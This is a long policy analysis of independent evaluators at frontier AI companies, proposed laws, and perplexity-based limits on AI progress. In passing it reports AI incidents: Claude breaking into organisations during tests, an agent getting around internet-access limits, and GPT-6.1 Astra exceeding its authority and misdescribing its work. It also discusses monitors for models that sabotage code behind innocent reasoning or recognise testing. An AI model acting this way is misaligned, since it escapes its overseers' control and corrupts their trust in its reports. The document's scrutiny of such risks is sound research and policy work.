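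thezvi welcomed the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he denied that it was employee-like access. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack channels, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made a similar complaint. They had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said, in essence, that it fired them for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why these conversations were happening, given Altman's pledge, and nobody had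 a good answer. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may lead other employees to tell evaluators less.

### METR's review of Anthropic as a test

METR's November 5 report on the speed of Anthropic's research is the best evidence so far of what deep access can achieve. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work was separate from the new scheme and began well before it, but showed why evaluators were a good idea.

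METR wanted to know how much AI was accelerating that research. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for future models, its own analyses of the acceleration, and internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR's access visibly changed the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR arrived at 1.9 because it included newer models the public had never seen. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration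 that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews reprints in German METR's unusually frank statement about the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it added a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. But it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, and it admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

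That reliance is more troubling because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it allowed several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to reconcile it. METR changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. Another competent team might have reached a different conclusion from the same files, but no such team has seen them.

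Redaction had mattered less in METR's earlier work. In its spring report on the risk of rogue deployments at four companies, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject. A company can describe weaknesses in its monitoring, once it has fixed them, without helping a competitor much, but an account of exactly why its research has sped up is almost by definition a trade secret. If so, outsiders will find it hardest to publish evidence on the question that worries Amodei most.

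A defender of the scheme might argue that the failure should not be overstated, and the record partly supports this. Readers who relied only on Anthropic's public report would have underestimated the acceleration, but an outside organisation told them so under its own name while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

### What Amodei wants the law to require

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) outlines five principles for legislation. Three concern outside scrutiny. Of the other two, one would limit how quickly companies use a new model to build its successor, and one would pace frontier AI development as a whole.

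Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, under the principle on risk assessment, a company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. A law of this kind would cover the weeks of internal use that a review at release misses. The company would disclose serious incidents publicly. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that nonetheless lists the principles in detail, adds that the company would share sensitive material with independent evaluators or regulators but would not necessarily publish it. This would partly address the problem of redactions, since a regulator could read what the public can't.

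The principle on testing and auditing would require tests by government agencies or by organisations they license. Testers would look for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security, and would try to steal the model's weights and the company's algorithmic secrets. If the government found the risk unacceptable, it could block the model's release, internal use or even training after a defined administrative process.

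The third would require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, either from the government or from government-licensed private organisations. They would be much more like bank supervisors than METR's team is now, because the company could no longer make them leave.

Amodei would apply all this only to frontier companies. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies that comply to remain open to lawsuits if they fail to take reasonable care. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the proposal as more detailed and more explicit about limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It also quotes Representative Greg Casar, who thinks slowing development is not enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

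Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law, though Diario TI notes that Amodei presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, though La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* suggests that the 100 have already moved. It found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, and it now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that it has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at flagging misuse.

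Outsiders can confirm little of this. METR's access is the best supported of Anthropic's measures, because METR has published reviews that draw on internal material. Press accounts of the delay, the staff moves and the 18,000 repairs rely on Amodei's essay. Readers of the essay can't tell whether the delay was deliberate or the schedule slipped, or whether a given repair fixed a serious security hole or just an out-of-date password. Someone with access to the project plans and the list of repairs could probably settle both questions within a week.

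### What binds the companies now

Most current arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, and OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way to keep the commitments it made there. The Accord is public and has the president's name on it, but no court can enforce it.

California and New York already have binding laws that require safety frameworks and system cards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes this and asks for regular risk reports and regular work with independent evaluators as well. The European Union's AI Act goes further than the state laws for general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk. The table also includes two California bills, as they stood in 2025, because they deal with the auditors themselves.

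| Instrument | Duty | Date | Penalty or pressure | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Signed September 29, 2026 | None in law | No |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | No |
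| EU rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |
| California SB 813 (2025 text) | Private bodies chosen by the state certify AI models whose developers apply | Bill of 2025 | None; certification helps a developer defend some injury lawsuits | No |
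| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | Auditors who carry out audits under state law enrol with a state agency | Enrolment by January 1, 2027 | The public can report an auditor's misconduct | No |

For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, 500 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation. A frontier company could pay the New York fine out of a few hours' revenue, so the state law works mainly through publicity and the risk of further lawsuits.

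The European Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and it can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. But it doesn't approve models before release, so a company can release one and argue with the Commission afterwards. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months.

None of this requires anything like METR's desks at Anthropic. thezvi suspects that companies could easily evade a legal duty to assess risks. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 but has a separate one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that it actually means to follow. He fears that Meta or xAI could meet every legal requirement with a risk report that contained very little useful information.

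### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators. A company can benefit from this even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and three evaluators each have an independent 50% chance of missing it. If the company can commission all three in private and publish only the best result, it has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one clean report.

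Accenture's position is the most awkward. Anthropic pays it directly for its work as an evaluator, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. If Accenture's consultants find something embarrassing at Anthropic, they put this other business at risk as well as the evaluation contract. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

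METR is in a stronger position. It is funded by donations, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It takes no payment for risk assessments, but METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that METR also uses the access companies provide for its own research and engineering. An organisation that exists to study frontier models would find it hard to do without that access. Still, METR was willing to criticise Anthropic publicly in May, and the company gave it the desks five months later anyway.

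Anthropic's policy framework proposes a better arrangement than the one the company follows. As The Decoder describes it, a company would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would also stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Public funding, or a levy on all frontier companies distributed by a regulator, would make evaluators more independent still, but the regulator would have to be trustworthy. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker quotes him complaining that Amodei says much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials with the power to switch it off.

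### Leaks and the shortage of people

Every evaluator with employee-like access is another person who could leak a secret or have a laptop stolen. AI companies worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. If a spy obtained a model's weights through an evaluator, giving evaluators access for the sake of safety would have caused a disaster. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

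The companies can reduce this risk without giving up much scrutiny. Evaluators can work on company hardware in company offices, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, and alignment evaluators rarely need to copy a model's weights. But the restrictions weaken scrutiny when they also hide evidence. METR's team can't examine the architecture of Anthropic's models, so if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to read, they would have to infer this from its behaviour or hear it from Anthropic's staff.

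There are also too few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and procedures that have been examined for decades. Six people who read everything an employee could read would spend most of their time keeping up. Krell sells security services, but the difference in staffing supports his point.

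Evaluators who read a random 300 of 5,000 incident records have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one that conceals a serious problem if 1% of the records do. If only one record does, the chance is 6%. A small team can therefore establish whether a company is generally careless, but it will probably miss a rare event unless the company's own monitoring or an employee flags it.

Small teams have nonetheless found a lot when they chose a narrow target. One METR employee spent three weeks in the spring attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and discovered several novel vulnerabilities, and the two researchers at OpenAI did the same in the summer. The insiders who built those systems had presumably looked for flaws too. Expertise can also grow if companies pay for it, but training an evaluator takes longer than releasing a model, and the companies compete for the same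 people. The EU's code of practice already allows for the shortage. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators unless they search and can't find qualified ones.

### Access without the power to stop

Suppose METR's team at Anthropic discovered on a Friday that managers had skipped a required test on a model due for release on Monday. The team could tell the company's leaders at once. It could also prepare a public report, but Anthropic would first check it for confidential material, and customers might well have the model before the report was published. thezvi criticizes the proposals for testing and auditing on the grounds that a test without consequences has no "teeth".

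One reply is that evaluators work better without a veto. Employees will speak more openly to someone who can't cancel their project, and a team of six with the power to delay a product worth billions would face lobbying and lawsuits that it would struggle to withstand. Evaluators could instead give evidence to people with the authority to act. If Anthropic had skipped a step in a framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. The European Commission could restrict the model in Europe.

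Neither would be likely to act by Monday. Under the law Amodei proposes, an agency could block the release, but the administrative process that protects companies from arbitrary decisions would take time. The agency would therefore need the power to order a short delay while it reviewed the evidence, and the evaluator would need a legal right to give it that evidence without asking the company first.

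## Limits shared between companies

When an agency delays one company's model, that company's rivals are free to carry on. Many people who build frontier models therefore believe that no safety team can enforce a limit that competitors ignore. Even if the team is honest and its tests are sound, every week of delay gives the chief executive another reason to overrule it. In July, Axios described a growing consensus that AI may soon need to slow down and that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

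OpenAI's rules let it relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. When OpenAI introduced this clause in April 2025, it also said it was relying more on automated tests that could keep up with faster releases, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025).

### Why each company gains by going first

Suppose companies A and B have each finished a model with doubtful safeguards. Each must choose whether to hold its model back for six months or release it now, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first. Higher numbers are better for the company.

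| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both release and get 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

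A safety team can sometimes change the numbers that determine this result. If it convinces management that the company itself would lose more than one point from accidents, lawsuits or lost customers by releasing, holding back becomes the better choice in both columns. But a company has little reason to count harm to strangers unless the law makes it pay.

The table also assumes that the companies choose only once. If they face the same choice with every new model, each can threaten to stop holding back for good once the other breaks the deal. Let T be the payoff from releasing alone, R the payoff when both hold back, P the payoff when both release, and δ the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one. If both always hold back, each gets a total of R/(1 − δ). A company that breaks the deal gets T now and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back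 is at least as good if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers in the table, δ must be at least 1/2, meaning the company must care at least half as much about the next round as about this one. If the first company to automate AI research expects to leave its rivals far behind, and this raises T to 10, the required δ rises to 7/8. A company that expects no next round has no reason to hold back. Belief in rapid self-improvement therefore makes a shared limit harder to keep, even though it also makes the limit seem more urgent.

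Amodei thinks competition can also push companies towards safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators fits his account, though the agreements it later signed were narrower. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

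### What pacing could mean

People who want to pace AI want different things. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", so companies would be restraining an acceleration that hasn't happened yet. Another supporter quoted there had no idea how to measure a speed limit.

A ceiling is easier to define than a speed limit, because companies need only agree on a level of capability and stop there until they meet some condition. They still need a common measure of capability. OpenAI had been looking for a workable scheme for some time. The Information reported in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* that in the autumn Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. It expected OpenAI to discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

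On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed a ceiling based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of such a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The Free Press Journal reports that he eventually wants a series of limits, each with its own condition. He also wants developers to agree on how to test such models and attack the safety cases for them before anyone uses them.

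He chose this milestone because he expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well as models improve. Models will probably become better at recognising when someone is testing or training them, and staff will learn less from reading the models' reasoning.

### How perplexity works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a test text, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average penalty for the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came:

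L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens in the test, and p is the probability the model assigned to token xᵢ given the tokens before it. Plain perplexity is e^L, the conversion used in *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026).

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.69. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. The model that began resolving open problems in mathematics had a log-perplexity of 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A log-perplexity of 0.70 is a perplexity of 2.01, roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss.

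The differences look small because they are averages. OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase, and much code is easy to predict. Presumably a better model improves mainly on a few difficult tokens, such as those that determine how a program solves its problem.

Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity also covers gains from better training methods. If researchers find a method that is twice as efficient, a company can build a better model with the same chips. For this reason, thezvi reports, Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, called perplexity a much better measure than computing power alone, though he was unsure it was exactly the right one. His colleague Ajeya Cotra called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and hoped other companies would publish their scores.

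Ordinary benchmarks have a different weakness. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that Pachocki thinks models had largely saturated these tests by the time of GPT-4, so the tests cannot be used to compare old and new models on one scale.

### An invented limit at 0.70

Suppose the frontier companies agree to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70 until monitoring improves. A reviewer inside one of them tests its model on a fixed set of one million tokens that were not in its training data. All the companies use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They also have to agree on how much text a model processes at a time, because *Rethinking Perplexity* found that scores depend on input length.

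Each week the reviewer tests a saved copy of the model before any post-training. The copies score 0.724, 0.713, 0.707 and 0.703. If the penalties on single tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the average is 1.5/√1,000,000, or 0.0015. Under the agreement, companies must stop two standard errors above the limit, at 0.703, so pretraining ends in the fourth week. The real error would be somewhat larger because neighbouring tokens are related, so a careful agreement would leave a wider margin.

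The company can still post-train this model, study it and perhaps sell it, but it cannot continue pretraining it or build a better one. The reviewer's job becomes easier in one respect, because a manager can no longer reply that a competitor will carry on anyway.

To lift the limit, the companies need a monitor that detects hidden intentions without relying on what the model writes. Outside evaluators could test such a monitor on 300 attempts by models trained to sabotage code secretly while writing innocent-looking reasoning. If the monitor catches all 300, the evaluators can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of attempts like these. If it misses one, that bound rises to about 1.6%. The monitor must also avoid flagging honest work, because one that flagged everything would catch every attempt.

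The evaluators then approve the monitor and the limit drops to 0.66, with a new test to pass at that level. The companies cannot reuse the old result because a smarter model might deceive the monitor in ways that the 300 trials did not include.

### Different tests, different scores

The real proposal is less precise. A score means little unless companies use the same test, and they currently use different test data and tokenizers. Microsoft has avoided this problem for one model because OpenAI gave Microsoft access to its test set and the two companies use the same tokenizer. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on that test set, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He called this a special case and suggested that companies might have to report bits per byte.

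Bits per byte measures a model's total penalty on a file against the file's size, however a company splits the file into tokens. Suppose one company splits a four-million-byte file into one million tokens and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.70 per token, for a total penalty of 700,000. Another company splits the same file into 800,000 longer tokens and its model scores 0.80, for a total of 640,000. The second model has the worse log-perplexity but predicts the file better. Dividing each total by four million times ln 2 gives 0.252 bits per byte for the first model and 0.231 for the second.

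Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be due to the choice of test data, because recent models train more heavily on code and OpenAI tests them on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous material, and his main result barely changed with the choice of test data. This is somewhat reassuring, but he could not test OpenAI's models.

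A ceiling also gives a company close to the limit a reason to cheat by making its model look worse, whereas companies normally want good scores. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. A company might find a subtler trick, such as training the model to do badly on text that resembles the test.

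Evaluators could respond by keeping the tests secret, changing them often, and looking for models that perform far better on real tasks than expected from their perplexity. An embedded evaluator could also inspect the training run for such tricks.

Even an honest perplexity score can mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the less accurate of two models sometimes gets the better score. For example, a model that chooses between two options and is right 90% of the time, but always with 99.9% confidence, has a log-perplexity of about 0.69, because confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A model that is right only 80% of the time, always with 70% confidence, gets a lower, and so better, score of about 0.53. A company should not assume that the model with the higher perplexity is less capable, particularly when the difference is small.

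### Gains after pretraining

The most damaging objection to a limit on perplexity is that models keep improving after pretraining. When a model learns to reason in steps, it becomes much more capable without predicting text any better. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have permitted nearly everything OpenAI released over the next three years.

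Ivanov estimated the size of this gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used their perplexity and release dates to predict their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. Models therefore improved about 52% as fast without progress in perplexity (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for closed models, a perplexity ceiling could at most halve the pace of progress.

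He was unsure whether it would hold. Once companies had reached the ceiling, they would move researchers and chips into post-training, which might then improve faster. Still, half speed may be a reasonable slowdown, and Pachocki asked for other measurements alongside perplexity. A limit on perplexity alone would still let companies keep training an existing model by reinforcement learning, even though OpenAI's own safety-case guidelines treat such training as dangerous enough to need special documents.

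### A floor nobody knows

No model can bring log-perplexity down to zero, because some text is unpredictable. Log-perplexity is the sum of the randomness in the data, which sets a floor, and the model's avoidable error. Mint quotes Pachocki as saying that nobody knows how high the floor is. If it is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of its remaining avoidable error. If it is 0.40, the same improvement removes only about 7%. Equal drops in log-perplexity may therefore reflect very unequal gains in ability, and the drops near the floor may matter most.

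This makes it hard to choose where the limits should go. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki does not know what will emerge between 0.70 and 0.68 either, and says OpenAI may not yet be testing for it. A limit at 0.70 could be needlessly cautious or too late.

Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* points out that Pachocki named no first limit and no date. OpenAI also hasn't named anyone to check the scores or decide when companies have reached the milestone. Until someone sets the limit and chooses a verifier, no company can break the rule, and a safety team has nothing to enforce. Leaving the limit open can be defended as the start of a negotiation, since a number chosen by OpenAI alone would probably suit OpenAI. Microsoft has promised to share its progress in pretraining, which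 is a smaller commitment than agreeing to stop.

### Limits relative to people

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman went further in a post they signed jointly with OpenAI, proposing limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Progress past each threshold would also require evidence of adequate safeguards, and the first test would concern how well people can still monitor the models.

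The argument behind the first principle differs from Pachocki's. He would lift a limit once people could monitor the next model. Altman and Brockman think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding, so alignment alone would not justify removing every limit. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that they call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is a poor measure of the gap between such a system and human understanding, because a score of 0.70 has no obvious human equivalent.

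Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, read the post as an elaborate way of saying there are no limits. His suspicion is reasonable, because a limit that a company can raise whenever it feels more confident may never stop anything. An evolving limit could still constrain the company if someone else had to approve each change. The day after the post, Altman predicted that progress would accelerate again in 2027 and that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knew of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He may believe this and also think companies should limit it, but at the event he only promoted the technology to customers.

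### Amodei's route through governments

Amodei would start with embedded evaluators, then have democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together. The United States would then seek to coordinate with China on safety while still using export controls to restrict China's access to advanced chips. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed powerful AI could be built safely.

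Export controls matter to his plan because a lead gives democracies room to slow down. If they are 12 months ahead and cut their progress to half speed while China continues at full speed, China gains half a month on them every month and catches up after 24 months. If the lead is only four months, China catches up after eight. The plan also includes better security because theft of a model's weights could end the lead overnight.

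He also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones is a small version of such a limit. The wait adds about 19% to a 75-day development cycle, but it would double the cycle if automated research cut it to 14 days. Even if training became instantaneous, the wait would limit a company to 26 generations of models a year. A fixed wait therefore has little effect now but would have much more if the feared acceleration arrived. It is useful only if staff can learn something important about the model in those two weeks.

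### The case against shared limits

Competition law is an obstacle to any private agreement on shared limits. The US Sherman Act forbids rivals from making deals that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise not to build better products looks like such a deal. A safety motive may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe work. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An agreement between AI companies would at least differ from the carmakers' in holding back something the companies consider dangerous rather than something that protected the public.

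Companies can reduce the legal risk by publishing their scores, working through an independent standards body, or asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would object. A law setting the limits would solve most of the problem, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

But a law requires a government willing to pass it. In their letter, the employees asked Washington to help build the means to slow down, and in September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On September 29, according to the Associated Press, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord he signed with six companies that day commits them to developing safety standards, which Altman cites as a basis for discussing perplexity, though Trump calls the accord "morally binding".

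A serious argument for Trump's position is that if the United States slows down and China doesn't, China may gain military and economic power that no later agreement can undo. The payoff table applies to countries too, with fewer courts and evaluators to detect a breach. Supporters of pacing answer that China also has reason to fear losing control of AI, and Amodei welcomes the channel the two governments have set up for reporting incidents. But that channel falls far short of a verified limit. Governments could count chips and inspect data centres, which are hard to hide, but they couldn't measure a model's perplexity that way. China may also see little reason to accept a limit from a country that is restricting its supply of chips.

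Critics also fear that shared limits would protect the leading companies, which would help write the standard and can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up can. But a ceiling would also help followers, who could keep improving while the leader waits. If OpenAI stopped at 0.70, Microsoft could catch up from 0.819. Followers therefore have more reason than the leader to accept a ceiling, unless the leader is afraid enough of going past it. Developers of open-weight models might refuse altogether, and a refusal by one capable developer could be enough to make the others abandon the limit.

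Delay also postpones benefits. If a ceiling halved the rate of progress for two years, later discoveries, including any new treatments for disease, would come about a year late. Suppose a million people died as a result. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. People who consider extinction impossible would count only the million deaths. Hubinger, who puts the chance above 10%, would accept a much longer delay if he thought it would help.

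### Whether rivals can believe a promise

A company will keep to a shared limit only if it believes its rivals will too. Anthropic made that harder to believe when it told investors in its share prospectus that Amodei's call for pacing did not describe its own timelines. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to avoid anything that resembled a promise. But OpenAI and Google can read the prospectus too, and it gives them reason not to treat the call as a commitment.

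Anthropic has since delayed one training run and adopted its 14-day wait, which is better evidence of its intentions. It has not published perplexity scores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI suspects that METR's unredacted report contains comparable figures and wants Anthropic to release them. thezvi agrees that it should, but notes that securities rules restrict what the company can say until December 14, after its sale of shares.

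## Do internal reviews stop models?

One argument that AI companies can't police themselves is that even an honest chief executive, when deciding whether to accept a release review, answers to investors who want revenue and knows that a rival may release first. The people bound by the company's rules can also rewrite those rules if they get in the way.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applies this argument to Anthropic. He grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes about the dangers. But he thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first, since Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, every part of Amodei's plan for pacing AI benefits Anthropic, and the company will revise any part that stops doing so.

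He is equally sceptical of embedded evaluators because he thinks such monitoring fails unless a government enforces it. He also asks who will pay them. He often sees Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If an evaluator with the same skills earns a fifth of that while working beside Anthropic's employees, he expects the evaluator to eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluator earns as much as the employees, the money will come from people invested in the company. He compares this arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

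METR's record is a partial answer, since it is funded by donations and has publicly criticised Anthropic. But Karpf's argument doesn't require evaluators to be corrupt. It implies that voluntary checks will give way when they become expensive, and one test of that is what companies want from the law. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on Amodei's latest essay, describes a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden state rules on outside evaluation and incident reporting. After it leaked, Anthropic said it would change the language on state laws. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly called for government tests and for a federal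 law that leaves states free to go further.

The best evidence against Karpf is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, since AI developers rarely withdraw a release over safety. The broadcaster KBC reported reactions from three outside experts, none of whom treated the cancellation as proof that internal review works. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute called it "a welcome sign" that OpenAI was taking safety seriously, but he wanted government-approved regulators to verify such judgements. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge thought it showed how much more OpenAI had to do, and said the companies had proved that the public can't rely solely on them. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found it "kind of crazy" that companies kept developing these capabilities after months of incidents.

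### What the companies have held back

Companies delayed models over safety before 2026, but usually not for long. A magazine passage reposted on Readwise says Anthropic's staff once feared that a new model had reached a higher danger level. They tested it for almost a week, decided it had not, and released it slightly late. Amodei called even that delay "painful". In July 2025, a week before the planned launch, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download to run more safety tests. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* notes that this was the model's second delay. OpenAI released it in early August.

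The delays of 2026 were longer, and several of them affected training as well as release.

| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | Apparent trigger | Who decided | How long | What it released anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | General release of Claude Mythos | The model's skill at finding software flaws | Anthropic | About four months | A restricted preview, then a public version |
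| Before mid-September | Meta's Muse | Safety and security work | Meta | "Several months" | Muse, after the delay |
| August | OpenAI's training of models for deployment, its largest planned training run, and other work on Astra and cybersecurity | Astra's possible Critical rating and the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Two weeks for the deployment training; until August 28 for the largest run | GPT-6 Astra, on September 3 |
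| August | Anthropic's outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Claude's break-ins at three organisations during tests | Anthropic | Several weeks | Claude Opus 5.5, on September 22 |
| Late September | Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | An agent that got around limits on internet access | OpenAI | At most about eight weeks | GPT-6.2 Astra, soon after training resumed |
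| September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority and described its work poorly | OpenAI | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days later |
| October | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | A higher standard for security and alignment | Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9 |
| November 30 (announced) | General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Safeguards against misuse | Anthropic | Until the safeguards improve | Earlier models stayed on sale |

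The companies chose each of these delays themselves, without an order from a court, regulator or outside evaluator, so every delay depended on managers who were willing to accept the drawbacks.

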